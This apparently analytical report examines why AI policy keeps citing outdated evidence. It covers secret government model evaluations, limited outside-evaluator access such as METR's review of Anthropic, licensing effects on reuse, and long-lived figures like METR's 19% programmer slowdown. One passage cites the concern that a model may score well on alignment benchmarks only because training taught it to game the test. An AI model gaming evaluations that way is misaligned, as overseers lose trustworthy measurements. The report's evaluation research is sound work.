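The seriousness of the threat is harder to judge. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two US government notices from 2 December. In its own notice, the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but not immediate, but nobody outside the small group with access can confirm this.

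### Classified government tests

Axios reported in July that US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models. Secrecy is useful here because a published hacking test could leak into training data and show attackers what to try.

By September the government appeared to be running such a process. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes a secret framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, requested the policy under freedom of information law, then sued for it. The government responded with 132 pages, which Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, says revealed the framework only "very partly".

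If the framework controls releases, the public release of a model suggests that officials did not object strongly enough to stop it. Outsiders can learn little about the model's abilities from this, because officials may have found it weak, or found it dangerous but accepted the company's safeguards. A delay is just as ambiguous, since companies also postpone releases for commercial reasons. The tests may well be the best available measurements of hacking ability, but journalists and legislators without clearance can't cite them.

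### Why access doesn't guarantee usable evidence

The obvious remedy is to give independent evaluators access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that such commitments produce useful results.

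Until then, evaluators had often lacked the time to learn much. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July that some testers said they had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model with a usage cap, so they reached the limit before finishing a large test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before the public did. Their results could therefore show little about what companies had been using internally for months.

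Better tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A benchmark with only 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing.

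More generous access helps only to a limited extent. Bot Mutiny reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks assessing Anthropic's research speed, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a general problem in research on whether humans could lose control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and it is hard to tell whether a model does well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to game the test. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, which outsiders can't assess without seeing the evidence.

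They also have to decide whether to trust the evaluators. Companies grant access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on [the companies'] good side". Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR took no payment for the assessment of research speed, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's conclusions were also less favorable to Anthropic than the company's public report, which counts against the idea that METR simply repeats what Anthropic wants to hear.

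*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and other specialists, asks companies to give evaluators full editorial control and let them describe their methods, findings and access. It also asks each company to use several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman promised.

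Editorial control has the most influence on whether anyone uses the results. A policymaker can repeat METR's conclusion about Anthropic, but if a committee asks for the evidence, most of what persuaded METR is unavailable. A journal article about a two-year-old model is much easier to defend because the committee can read how the researchers tested it.

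## Does free availability cause older evidence to be reused?

A committee can check a journal article more easily than a confidential report, but only if its staff can get the article. Free evidence may therefore stay in use after newer evidence appears that costs money or comes with restrictions. No published study appears to isolate this effect for claims about AI. Researchers have measured similar effects for magazine pictures, gene sequences and journal articles, and the results depend on what "free" means, because some material is free to read but its license doesn't allow readers to copy or build on it.

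### Baseball pictures on Wikipedia

The clearest evidence on licensing comes from *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?* (Nagaraj, 2017). In December 2008, Google Books put every back issue of the American magazine *Baseball Digest* online, free to read. The publisher had failed to renew its copyright on issues from before 1964, so people could also copy those. Later issues were still under copyright.

Nagaraj counted how often Wikipedia cited issues from 1944 to 1984, before and after the scans appeared, and calculated:

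effect = change in citations to issues from before 1964 − change in citations to later issues

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as Wikipedia's growth. The estimate would be wrong if something besides copyright, such as a revival of interest in players from the 1950s, had made the older issues more popular after 2008. Nagaraj found little sign of that. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until the scans appeared, and the gains dropped sharply at the copyright cutoff. Issues from 1963 gained about 51 citations by 2012, while those from 1964 gained about 17.

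On average, each year of out-of-copyright issues gained 5.6 more citations than a year of later issues, or about 135% of the overall average of 4.2. A version of the analysis that uses logarithms, which give less weight to a few heavily cited years, puts the effect at 32%. Nagaraj recommends the lower figure as the more conservative one. (The abstract says that copyright *reduces* citations by up to 135%, but nothing can fall by more than 100%.)

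Almost all of the effect came from pictures:

| Average citations per year of issues, as of 2012 | Out of copyright | In copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Text | 11.0 | 10.2 |

A Wikipedia editor can put a copyrighted article into new words and cite it, but can't do that with a photograph.

The scans seem to have made a large difference to both groups. Text citations to copyrighted issues rose from almost none to about ten for each year of issues, although nobody had permission to copy them. Nagaraj also compared baseball players' pages with those of basketball players, which the scans could not have affected, and again found a large increase. Being free to read was enough to increase text citations, but pictures also needed a free licence.

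The gap between the two groups became clear only around 2011, when some of Wikipedia's most active editors learned that the older issues were in the public domain. Copying those issues had always been legal, but this had little effect until the editors knew about it.

### Gene sequences under contract

The restrictions on *Baseball Digest* came from copyright law, but AI companies mostly restrict users through contracts. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied such a contract. In 2001 Celera, a private company, released a draft of the human genome. Anyone could view it, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but users had to agree not to redistribute it. Companies needed a licence for any commercial product. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its sequences in the public domain and had re-sequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003,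 which ended the restrictions.

Williams first compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in the same year, 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene and 2.1 per public-project gene. Of the Celera genes, 3.0% were used in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the public project's genes.

This comparison is unfair to Celera, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early. After Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the difference fell from 0.88 papers to 0.33, which is about 15% of the average for all genes.

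Two other comparisons deal with this problem more directly. One follows the same genes over time. Each had 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera's terms applied, a drop equal to 45% of the yearly average. The other compares Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Earlier research doesn't predict which group a gene fell into, so the timing was probably close to random. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers, but in later years scientists still knew less about the function of the genes released in 2003. The extra year of restrictions seems to have lost them about a year of research that nobody later made up.

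Williams puts the overall reduction in later research and products at 20 to 30%, although individual estimates range from about 12% to 45%. She also cites a study of genetically engineered mice in which ending DuPont's restrictions raised citations to related papers by 20 to 40%.

Some scientists may have switched to unrestricted genes instead of doing less research, in which case the figures overstate the total loss to science. For AI evidence, though, such a switch is the main concern, because it would mean that people work with whatever they can use freely.

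The terms may also have deterred people they were not aimed at. One academic told Williams that she wasn't sure whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students.

Not every legal restriction has this effect. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) used successful and unsuccessful patent applications to compare genes with and without patents, and found that the patents had no important effect on later research or investment. A plausible reason for the difference is that Celera's contract restricted access to the data, while anyone can look up a patented sequence.

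### Free journal articles have more readers but not more citations

Studies of journal articles usually find that free ones get more citations, but this may be because authors pay to make their best work free. To avoid this problem, Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, randomly chose which new articles to make free in 11 American Physiological Society journals. They made 247 free and left 1,372 available only to subscribers.

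In the first six months, the free articles had 89% more full-text downloads and 23% more visitors than the rest. But after nine to twelve months, other papers had cited 59% of the free articles and 63% of the rest. After adjustments, the free articles had 5% fewer citations (95% confidence interval: 19% fewer to 10% more). The trial therefore makes a large citation advantage unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

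The trial was short because the society makes all its articles free after a year. *Open access, readership, citations* (Davis, 2011) extended the research to 36 journals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities, with 712 free articles and 2,533 controls. After three years the result was the same.

Stevan Harnad, an information scientist at the University of Southampton, objected in Physics World's *Study queries open access benefits* that the sample was too small, and said that studies which found a citation advantage outnumbered the others by eight to one. That count is weak evidence if most of the studies have the same flaw. Yeo, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a review that judged only three of 134 studies to have a low risk of bias. One of the three found an advantage, one found none and one was inconclusive.

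Davis and colleagues suggest that most people who write papers already have subscriptions or can get a copy from a colleague, and that some cite an article after reading only its abstract. Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the later trial suggests that free articles mainly benefit people who read research but rarely publish it. That describes most policy staff, but the trials counted citations only in academic literature, so they don't show whether the extra readers used the articles in briefings or reports.

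An older paper, *Impact of FUTON and NAA bias on visibility of research* (Murali et al., 2004), examined FUTON bias, the tendency to use articles with "full text on the Net". It compared 324 medical journals and found that going online might increase a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles. The increase tended to be greater for journals that put full articles online. But journals chose whether to go online, and the more successful ones may have done so earlier.

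In *The effect of online status on the impact factors*, Mueller, Murali and colleagues checked which general medicine journals were online through an institution's subscription, so a journal could count as FUTON even if the public had to pay for it. Their research on FUTON bias is therefore better evidence that people prefer what is convenient than that they prefer what is free.

### Citations in policy documents

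Policy documents seem to favour free articles more than academic papers do. Taylor (2026), in *Evaluating open access advantages for citations and altmetrics (2011–2021)*, analysed 33.3 million articles and calculated:

ratio = share of free articles with a policy citation / share of other articles with a policy citation

The ratio was 1.63 for articles from 2011 and 2.13 for those from 2019. It exceeded 3 for 2020 and 2021, when publishers made much COVID-19 research free. But policy citations are rare. Even in the social sciences, which had some of the highest rates, policy documents had cited only about 5% of free articles from 2011 and 4% of those that weren't free.

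Taylor didn't assign access at random, so free articles may differ in other ways, such as more often covering subjects that governments care about. Taylor argues that if authors mainly made their best work free, the advantage should have shrunk as free publication became common, but for policy citations it grew. However, many funders let publishers charge for an article for its first twelve months, so some of the articles counted as free may not have been free when officials found them.

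Scott, Kim and Wood (2025), in *The Drivers of Science Referenced in US EPA Regulatory Impact Analyses*, compared the articles cited in 255 US Environmental Protection Agency assessments of proposed rules with articles on similar subjects that the agency had not cited. Free articles were more likely to be cited, as were articles that the agency had funded or its staff had helped write. A journal's prestige didn't predict whether officials used an article at all. The analysis accounts for these factors together, but the agency may have used some free articles because they were more useful.

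In *Do open access articles get quoted more often in policy?*, Overton, a company that indexes policy documents, compared free and paywalled articles published in *Nature Communications* between 2014 and 2016. Policy documents cited the free ones more, but Overton described the results as not very clear-cut. Differences between journals can't explain the gap, but differences between authors who paid for free access and those who didn't could.

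In another Overton analysis, *Does Open Access Result In More Policy Citations?*, Stephan (2022) measured what share of the articles cited in policy documents were free, and tentatively concluded that free articles have an advantage. That share is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all relevant articles, cited or not, were free. In Taylor's data, about 55% of all articles from 2021 were free.

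### Which AI evidence depends on a licence?

An analyst has to copy a dataset of AI test scores to do anything new with it, as was true of the baseball pictures and Celera's genes. If the license for the best current dataset forbids redistribution but the license for an older one doesn't, an analyst who wants to publish a chart or an exposure measure may choose the older one. Everyone who reuses the result then relies on old scores too. The earlier studies make this effect plausible, but their percentages don't apply to AI.

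A single score is more like the magazine's text. Copyright doesn't stop anyone from repeating it, so licensing should have almost no effect on how often people quote it. Licensing should affect charts more than scores, but less than it affected baseball pictures. An analyst may need permission to copy a chart but can usually redraw it from the numbers, whereas a Wikipedia editor can't recreate a 1955 photograph of a player.

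None of these studies shows what people do when they can choose between an old free result and a newer restricted one. The free issues of *Baseball Digest* were the older ones, but a photograph from 1964 doesn't make one from 1963 wrong. The Celera case comes closest, because its customers could have waited up to two years for free data. Some drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year instead. Craig Venter, who led Celera, explained, "They didn't want to wait for it." But a drug company can lose a lot of money by waiting, while an official who cites an old benchmark score may never notice any harm from it.

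Free AI evidence is also often newer than the alternatives. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, the models tested in preprints, which are free, were much closer to the frontier than those tested in journal articles. Developers publish their own scores for free on the day they release a model. If policymakers used whatever was free, their evidence would probably be more up to date than it is now. Free availability favours old results mainly when people also want peer review, independence from the developer or the right to reuse the data.

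### Predictions for staff without journal subscriptions

If the findings on policy citations reflect a real effect of access, staff without subscriptions should cite more free sources than colleagues with subscriptions. Whether this makes their evidence newer or older would depend on their office's citation rules. Staff who may cite preprints should end up citing tests of newer models, while those who must cite peer-reviewed work would be limited to free journal articles, which usually test older models.

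A paywall may also change how people describe a study without changing which study they cite. In the trial by Davis and colleagues, free articles had 24% fewer abstract downloads, probably because readers went straight to the full text. Staff who can't open the full text have to rely on the abstract, which often presents the result as a finding about AI in general. They are therefore likely to leave out the model's name and the test date more often than staff with subscriptions. A subscription would only partly solve this, since many full texts omit the date too.

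Dataset licences should matter most to analysts who produce charts and statistics, even if they subscribe to every journal, and much less to people writing speeches. Opening a new dataset may have little effect until someone tells those analysts about it, as with the baseball pictures.

### How to test the effect on AI policy

A convincing test would have to separate access from licensing. For example, a company that regularly updates AI test results on many different tasks could leave all its old results free and randomly assign each new one to one of three groups:

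- free to read and reuse
- free to read, but not to redistribute
- available only to subscribers

Researchers would count how often policy documents used the new result and the old one. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of licensing, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of access. If licensing keeps old estimates in use, the old results should stay in use longer in the second group than in the first, especially in charts and datasets.

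Policy citations are so rare that the effect of a licence on them is hard to detect. Suppose policy documents cite 5% of the results that nobody may redistribute, and a free licence doubles that to 10%. Researchers would need about 430 results in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the licence raised the figure by only 30%, to 6.5%, they would need about 3,800 in each group, far more than most providers could supply.

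Overton's index includes documents from think tanks and non-governmental organisations (*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, 2026), so researchers counting the citations would have to separate these from government documents. They would also have to search the text for scores that officials quote without a reference.

In a smaller experiment, several hundred policy staff could each write a short briefing on what AI can do. They would all use the same search tool, but with randomly assigned access and licensing terms on the newest results. Researchers could then check which models the figures in each briefing describe. This would show whether access and licensing affect which evidence people choose, although staff might be more careful in an experiment than they normally are. It would also miss figures that officials copy from earlier briefings without checking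 the source.

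## Why do old AI results keep being cited after newer ones appear?

Some of the longest-lived figures about AI come from papers that anyone can read for free, so paywalls can't be the whole reason they last. A 2025 trial found that AI made experienced programmers about 19% slower, and a 2023 study found that one version of ChatGPT had invented 55% of its references. A third figure, that an AI assistant makes programmers 55% faster, overstates the benefit of AI. People were still repeating all three in 2026.

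### The programmers who took 19% longer

The first figure comes from METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects (software whose code is public). The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then decided at random, task by task, whether the programmer could use AI. Those who could mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The result is a change in time:

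change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Programmers in one trial took 19% longer when they used AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

One trial of this size can't settle much. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a post on LessWrong, assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, the results of repeat trials could range from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to 193% more, even if AI didn't improve. A slowdown would still be more likely than a speedup, with a probability of 66% to 79%.

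Becker and colleagues were careful to date their result. The paper's title includes "Early-2025", the abstract names the tools and the months, and they warn that future models might well speed up programmers in exactly the same setting. METR's announcement was blunter. An extract from it that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog in July 2025 contains the phrase "AI makes them slower". The sentence before it mentions early-2025 tools, but anyone who copied only that phrase had a present-tense claim about AI in general from the researchers themselves.

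### A follow-up that programmers avoided

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they didn't trust the results.

| Experiment | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
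| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

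Suppose a programmer has eight equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer holds back two of the tasks that AI helps with from the experiment, the measured saving on the remaining six is about 17%.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this. The overall speedup was about 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the ones they had most reason to hold back.

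METR had other difficulties. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some participants ran AI agents in the background while they did something else, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken. One programmer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. I think that is about right. Most of the known problems with the data make AI look less useful than it was, which is a reason to believe there was an improvement but not to trust any particular estimate of its size.

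### Repetitions of the 19% in 2026

Some of the repetition began before METR's announcement. On 5 January 2026, Fortune ran an article by Rogelberg (2026), *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, which calls the trial "a recent study". According to a note at the end, a version of the article first appeared in July 2025. The article does include the researchers' warning that they had measured the technology at one point in time.

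The next day, Benzinga's *AI Tools May Slow Experienced Developers Instead Of Boosting Productivity* (2026) repeated the finding. It gave the study's date but, like Rogelberg, wrongly described the participants as having an average of five years' experience. They typically had more than a decade, and the five years were the time they had spent on their particular project. Benzinga's headline credits a "report", so the mistake probably came from Fortune rather than the paper.

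Eight days after METR announced its update in February, the technology writer Dubach (2026) published an article on AI coding tools. Its first key takeaway gave the 19% slowdown without saying when it was measured or with which tools. In October, Dubach added the later estimates and their intervals to the article and wrote that the slowdown was "not a current verdict on experienced developers generally", but kept the headline, *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

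The figure reached the US Senate in June. In written testimony to the Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, acknowledged that the trial was small but concluded from it that AI "has real limits, especially at the upper end of the skill distribution". The passage doesn't mention the February announcement, which was by then fifteen weeks old. (It also swaps the economists' forecast with the machine-learning experts', which makes no difference to the argument.)

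Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, did consider how quickly AI changes. On legal work, Rinehart compares a 2023 trial with GPT-4 to one from April 2026 and notes that the effect seems to be evolving with the models. No such newer trial was available to cite for experienced programmers, just a notice explaining why an attempt at one had failed.

In July 2026, a year after the original paper, the Chinese portal Sina ran an item headlined *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), or "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". The headline's figure was also wrong, because someone who takes 19% longer over each task does about 16% less work in an hour.

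### Misreadings of the update

Other writers found the update but misread it. The blog post *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), published in April, claimed that developers were "still 19% slower". Seven weeks earlier, the same blog had reported the redesign and the selection problem in *METR Redesigns Its AI Productivity Study* (2026), so its author evidently knew about both. AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting* (2026) calls the method behind METR's February findings "rigorous" and gives the $50 pay rate, which comes from the experiment METR had just called unreliable.

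Some people made the opposite mistake and overstated the update. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), an April blog post, warns about posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The 18% was the estimate for ten returning programmers, and its interval ranged from a large speedup to a modest slowdown.

METR's own summary may have encouraged this reading. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The report then calls the method unreliable, but its first sentence is much firmer than anything in the full announcement.

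O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports the trial correctly, giving both the original result and the update with its caveats. That takes several sentences, and many pieces that repeated the original result gave the trial only one or two.

### Newer studies measure different things

METR has published more since February, but no new estimate of the same quantity. In May it reported a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded, and made them three times as fast.

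There are good reasons not to replace the 19% with these figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value, but it shows how wrong such estimates can be.

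Speed can increase more than value because people choose different tasks once they have AI. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week and count that as a huge gain in speed, even though the chart adds little to the project. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, also from May, METR separates three measures: speed on the tasks people did before they had AI, speed on the tasks they do now, and the value of the work. The 2025 trial is closest to measuring the first, but most people asked how much AI helps them probably think of the second.

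METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) solves the recruitment problem by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is direct evidence that the newer model helps more on that task. The study didn't measure how long the work would have taken without AI, so the speedup can't be compared with the 19%.

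Studies of companies measure other outcomes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms. They found that AI raised coding productivity but that software output rose by less, partly because colleagues took longer to review code that agents had helped to write. Research described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* found up to 180% more coding activity but only 30% more software releases. A writer replacing the "19% slower" figure could therefore choose 30%, 180% or a threefold gain, none of which is directly comparable with it.

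### The references that ChatGPT invented

The second figure is older and comes from *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then searched for each of the 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained errors.

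Journalists covering false references in official documents still quoted these percentages in 2026. The study was relevant because it shows that a chatbot can produce a convincing reference to a work that doesn't exist. But the percentages come from two 2023 models writing literature reviews. They don't measure how often a current model invents a reference, let alone how many invented references remain in a report that officials have read before publication.

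The study's own results are a reason not to treat its figures as permanent. The share of invented references fell by two-thirds between two models that OpenAI released within about four months of each other.

Newer evidence exists but is harder to quote. In the April 2026 legal trial that Rinehart describes, 137 law students received six realistic tasks. One of the tools retrieved legal sources before answering, which reduced the number of invented citations, but Rinehart doesn't give a rate. Even if the trial supplied one, it would apply to law students using a specialised product, so a journalist writing about a health ministry's report would have some reason to prefer the older, more general figure.

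### An old figure that flatters AI

The third figure comes from GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot. In a 2022 study, programmers with Copilot finished a task about 55% faster than those without it. According to Dubach, companies were still using the figure in sales presentations in 2026.

The Copilot estimate is based on 35 people who completed one task, writing a simple web server in JavaScript, and its confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. Becker and colleagues object that the task is unlike most software development, and that Copilot's training data probably included many similar programs. The programs had to pass several automatic tests, so Dubach goes a little too far in saying that nobody assessed the quality of the results, but a large project would apply a much higher standard.

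The figure overstates what AI can do because salespeople apply it to work that GitHub didn't test, not because it is old. A 2026 model would almost certainly write the same server faster than Copilot did, so rerunning the experiment with it would make the sales claim more exaggerated.

The claim that AI writes 41% of all code is also inflated and has a similar history. Dubach traces it to Emad Mostaque, an AI entrepreneur, who took a GitHub figure about Copilot users and applied it to all code. Dubach prefers estimates of 25% to 30%, but one of those describes code from late 2024, so it may be outdated for a reader in late 2026.

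### Why the old figures last

All three figures are short, and each fits into a sentence about AI without the name of a model. The 19% also gives people a reason to dismiss anyone who disputes it, because the programmers in the trial thought AI had helped them when it hadn't. If a programmer in 2026 reports that AI saves hours a day, a sceptic can reply that the people in the trial thought it saved them time too. The reply has some force, but it would sound just as convincing if AI had become ten times more useful since the trial.

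Old results also keep being cited because writers use them to contrast with each other. AlgeriaTech and Dubach both set GitHub's 55% speedup against the slowdown in METR's trial, because a story about hype and disappointment needs both results. According to the reference page *METR 2025 RCT*, PwC's 2026 report on AI in software development similarly presents the trial as a cautionary contrast to more optimistic surveys. A writer who replaced the trial's result with "probably faster now, but nobody knows by how much" would lose that contrast.

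That reference page also copies from a secondary source, summarising the trial from PwC's account, but it states that the original study has not yet been consulted. Most writers who do this don't disclose it, and readers can detect it only through a copied error like Benzinga's. Each copy tends to be shorter than the last, and the model names and dates are the easiest details to cut.

Restricted access explains little in these cases. METR's paper and the ChatGPT study are free, and both abstracts name the models. METR also published the data from both of its experiments. In general, though, restricted access probably makes the problem worse, because many readers see only the abstract.

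Updates to a result reach people less easily than the original did. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls the 2025 trial being "all over the place", but says its writer came across the February announcement only long afterwards. On 5 December 2026, METR's front page still featured the 2025 trial and not the announcement that qualifies it. Links in old news stories also lead to the original paper, which is unchanged.

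I suspect old results keep being cited mainly because no comparable newer ones exist, at least among careful writers. Rinehart used newer evidence where a new trial existed. A new trial with programmers would be expensive and may no longer be possible in the old form. The tasks in the first trial took roughly 490 hours, which at $150 an hour is about $74,000 in pay alone. METR expects such trials to become more expensive as working without AI becomes slower relative to working with it.

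*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes estimating once how long a set of tasks would take without AI, then timing people on them with each new model. It puts the cost at around $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that for specialists. This would produce regular updates, but each would depend on an estimate of how long the work takes without AI, whereas the 2025 trial measured that time.

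METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic could have given policymakers a newer figure to cite in place of older ones, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. This secrecy was unrelated to contract terms on ordinary use of a model.

### How outdated results differ from retracted ones

Scientists also keep citing papers after journals retract them. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages that cited a biomedical paper after its retraction. Only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Old AI results probably keep being cited for some of the same reasons, since authors copy references from one another and corrections reach fewer readers than the claims they correct.

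The comparison with retracted papers fails because an outdated result isn't necessarily flawed. A journal retracts a paper for a flaw in the paper itself, such as fabricated data or a serious error, and readers should then stop relying on it. METR has not withdrawn its 2025 result and has no reason to, since newer models don't make the measurement wrong.

When a paper is retracted, the journal marks it on a specific date, databases can copy the mark, and software can warn an author who tries to cite it. No journal is responsible for announcing that a finding about GPT-4 no longer describes current models, and it would be hard to choose a date for the announcement. The 55% figure for invented references was out of date as a description of OpenAI's best model before the study appeared, because it came from an older model than GPT-4, which the study also tested.

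So an outdated result can usually be fixed by rewording the sentence and keeping the citation. Rinehart's testimony would have needed only the words "with early-2025 tools" and a clause about the February announcement. Leaving out the trial would have made the testimony worse because, as far as METR knows, it is still the only study that has compared how programmers thought AI affected their speed with how it actually did, for the same people and on the same measure. Anyone who wants to know how far to trust self-reports from 2026 still has to cite it.

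## Which official assessments and laws rest on old measurements?

An outdated official index or law is harder to correct than an outdated sentence in testimony, because other officials build on it and changing it takes a formal procedure. The OECD clearly dated the evidence in its main assessment of AI, but people who reuse the results tend to leave out the date. Laws that use compute thresholds have a different problem, because the amount of computation used to train a model has become a weaker guide to what the model can do.

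### How the OECD rates AI

In June 2025 the OECD, which advises the governments of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators. They rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, such as language and handling objects. Level 1 covers problems that researchers solved long ago, while AI at level 5 could replicate every aspect of the human ability. The OECD suggests using the ratings to carry out the EU's AI Act, identify the jobs that AI could affect and decide what schools should teach.

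A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales. For each ability, they looked for the highest level at which AI performed reliably. They used benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. Language has thousands of tests, but social interaction and creativity have few, so the ratings for those two depend much more on opinion. Another 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024.

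To place AI at a given level, one OECD chapter requires it to show "most aspects" of that level consistently, while another refers to "all aspects". The difference affects the language rating because the experts placed the best language models on the border between levels 2 and 3. The models had wide knowledge and handled many languages, but reasoned poorly, invented facts and couldn't keep learning from experience. They got a 3 under the looser rule and would probably have got a 2 under the stricter one.

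The OECD's overview also makes level 3 sound more impressive than the full scale does. It describes AI at that level as having "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", whereas the full description mentions only "some forms of" problem solving, logic and social reasoning. An official who reads only the overview could rate GPT-4o's reasoning more highly than the experts did.

| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating |
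|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o and similar models |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and checking software that follows explicit rules |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing system |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The best language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI |
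| Vision | 3 | Leading vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

The OECD states in several chapters that its ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. The experts considered an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found it too unreliable to change the problem-solving rating. They left o3, DeepSeek R1 and the AI agents of 2025 for the next edition, although o3 and R1 were already public when the indicators came out.

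Some ratings don't depend on a recent model. AlphaZero dates from 2017, and the experts considered language models typical of level 2 for creativity. The rule-based programs outscored language models on problem solving. The OECD team put language models at level 1 there in *From PISA to AI*, a post announcing the indicators.

The problem-solving rating is the most likely to have changed since. Level 3 includes exam-style word problems in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Between early 2025 and November 2026, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, rose from 8% to 74.2%. A rating of 2 would now be hard to defend, although the exam doesn't measure social and ethical reasoning, which level 3 also covers.

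### Did the 2026 exposure measure use new ratings?

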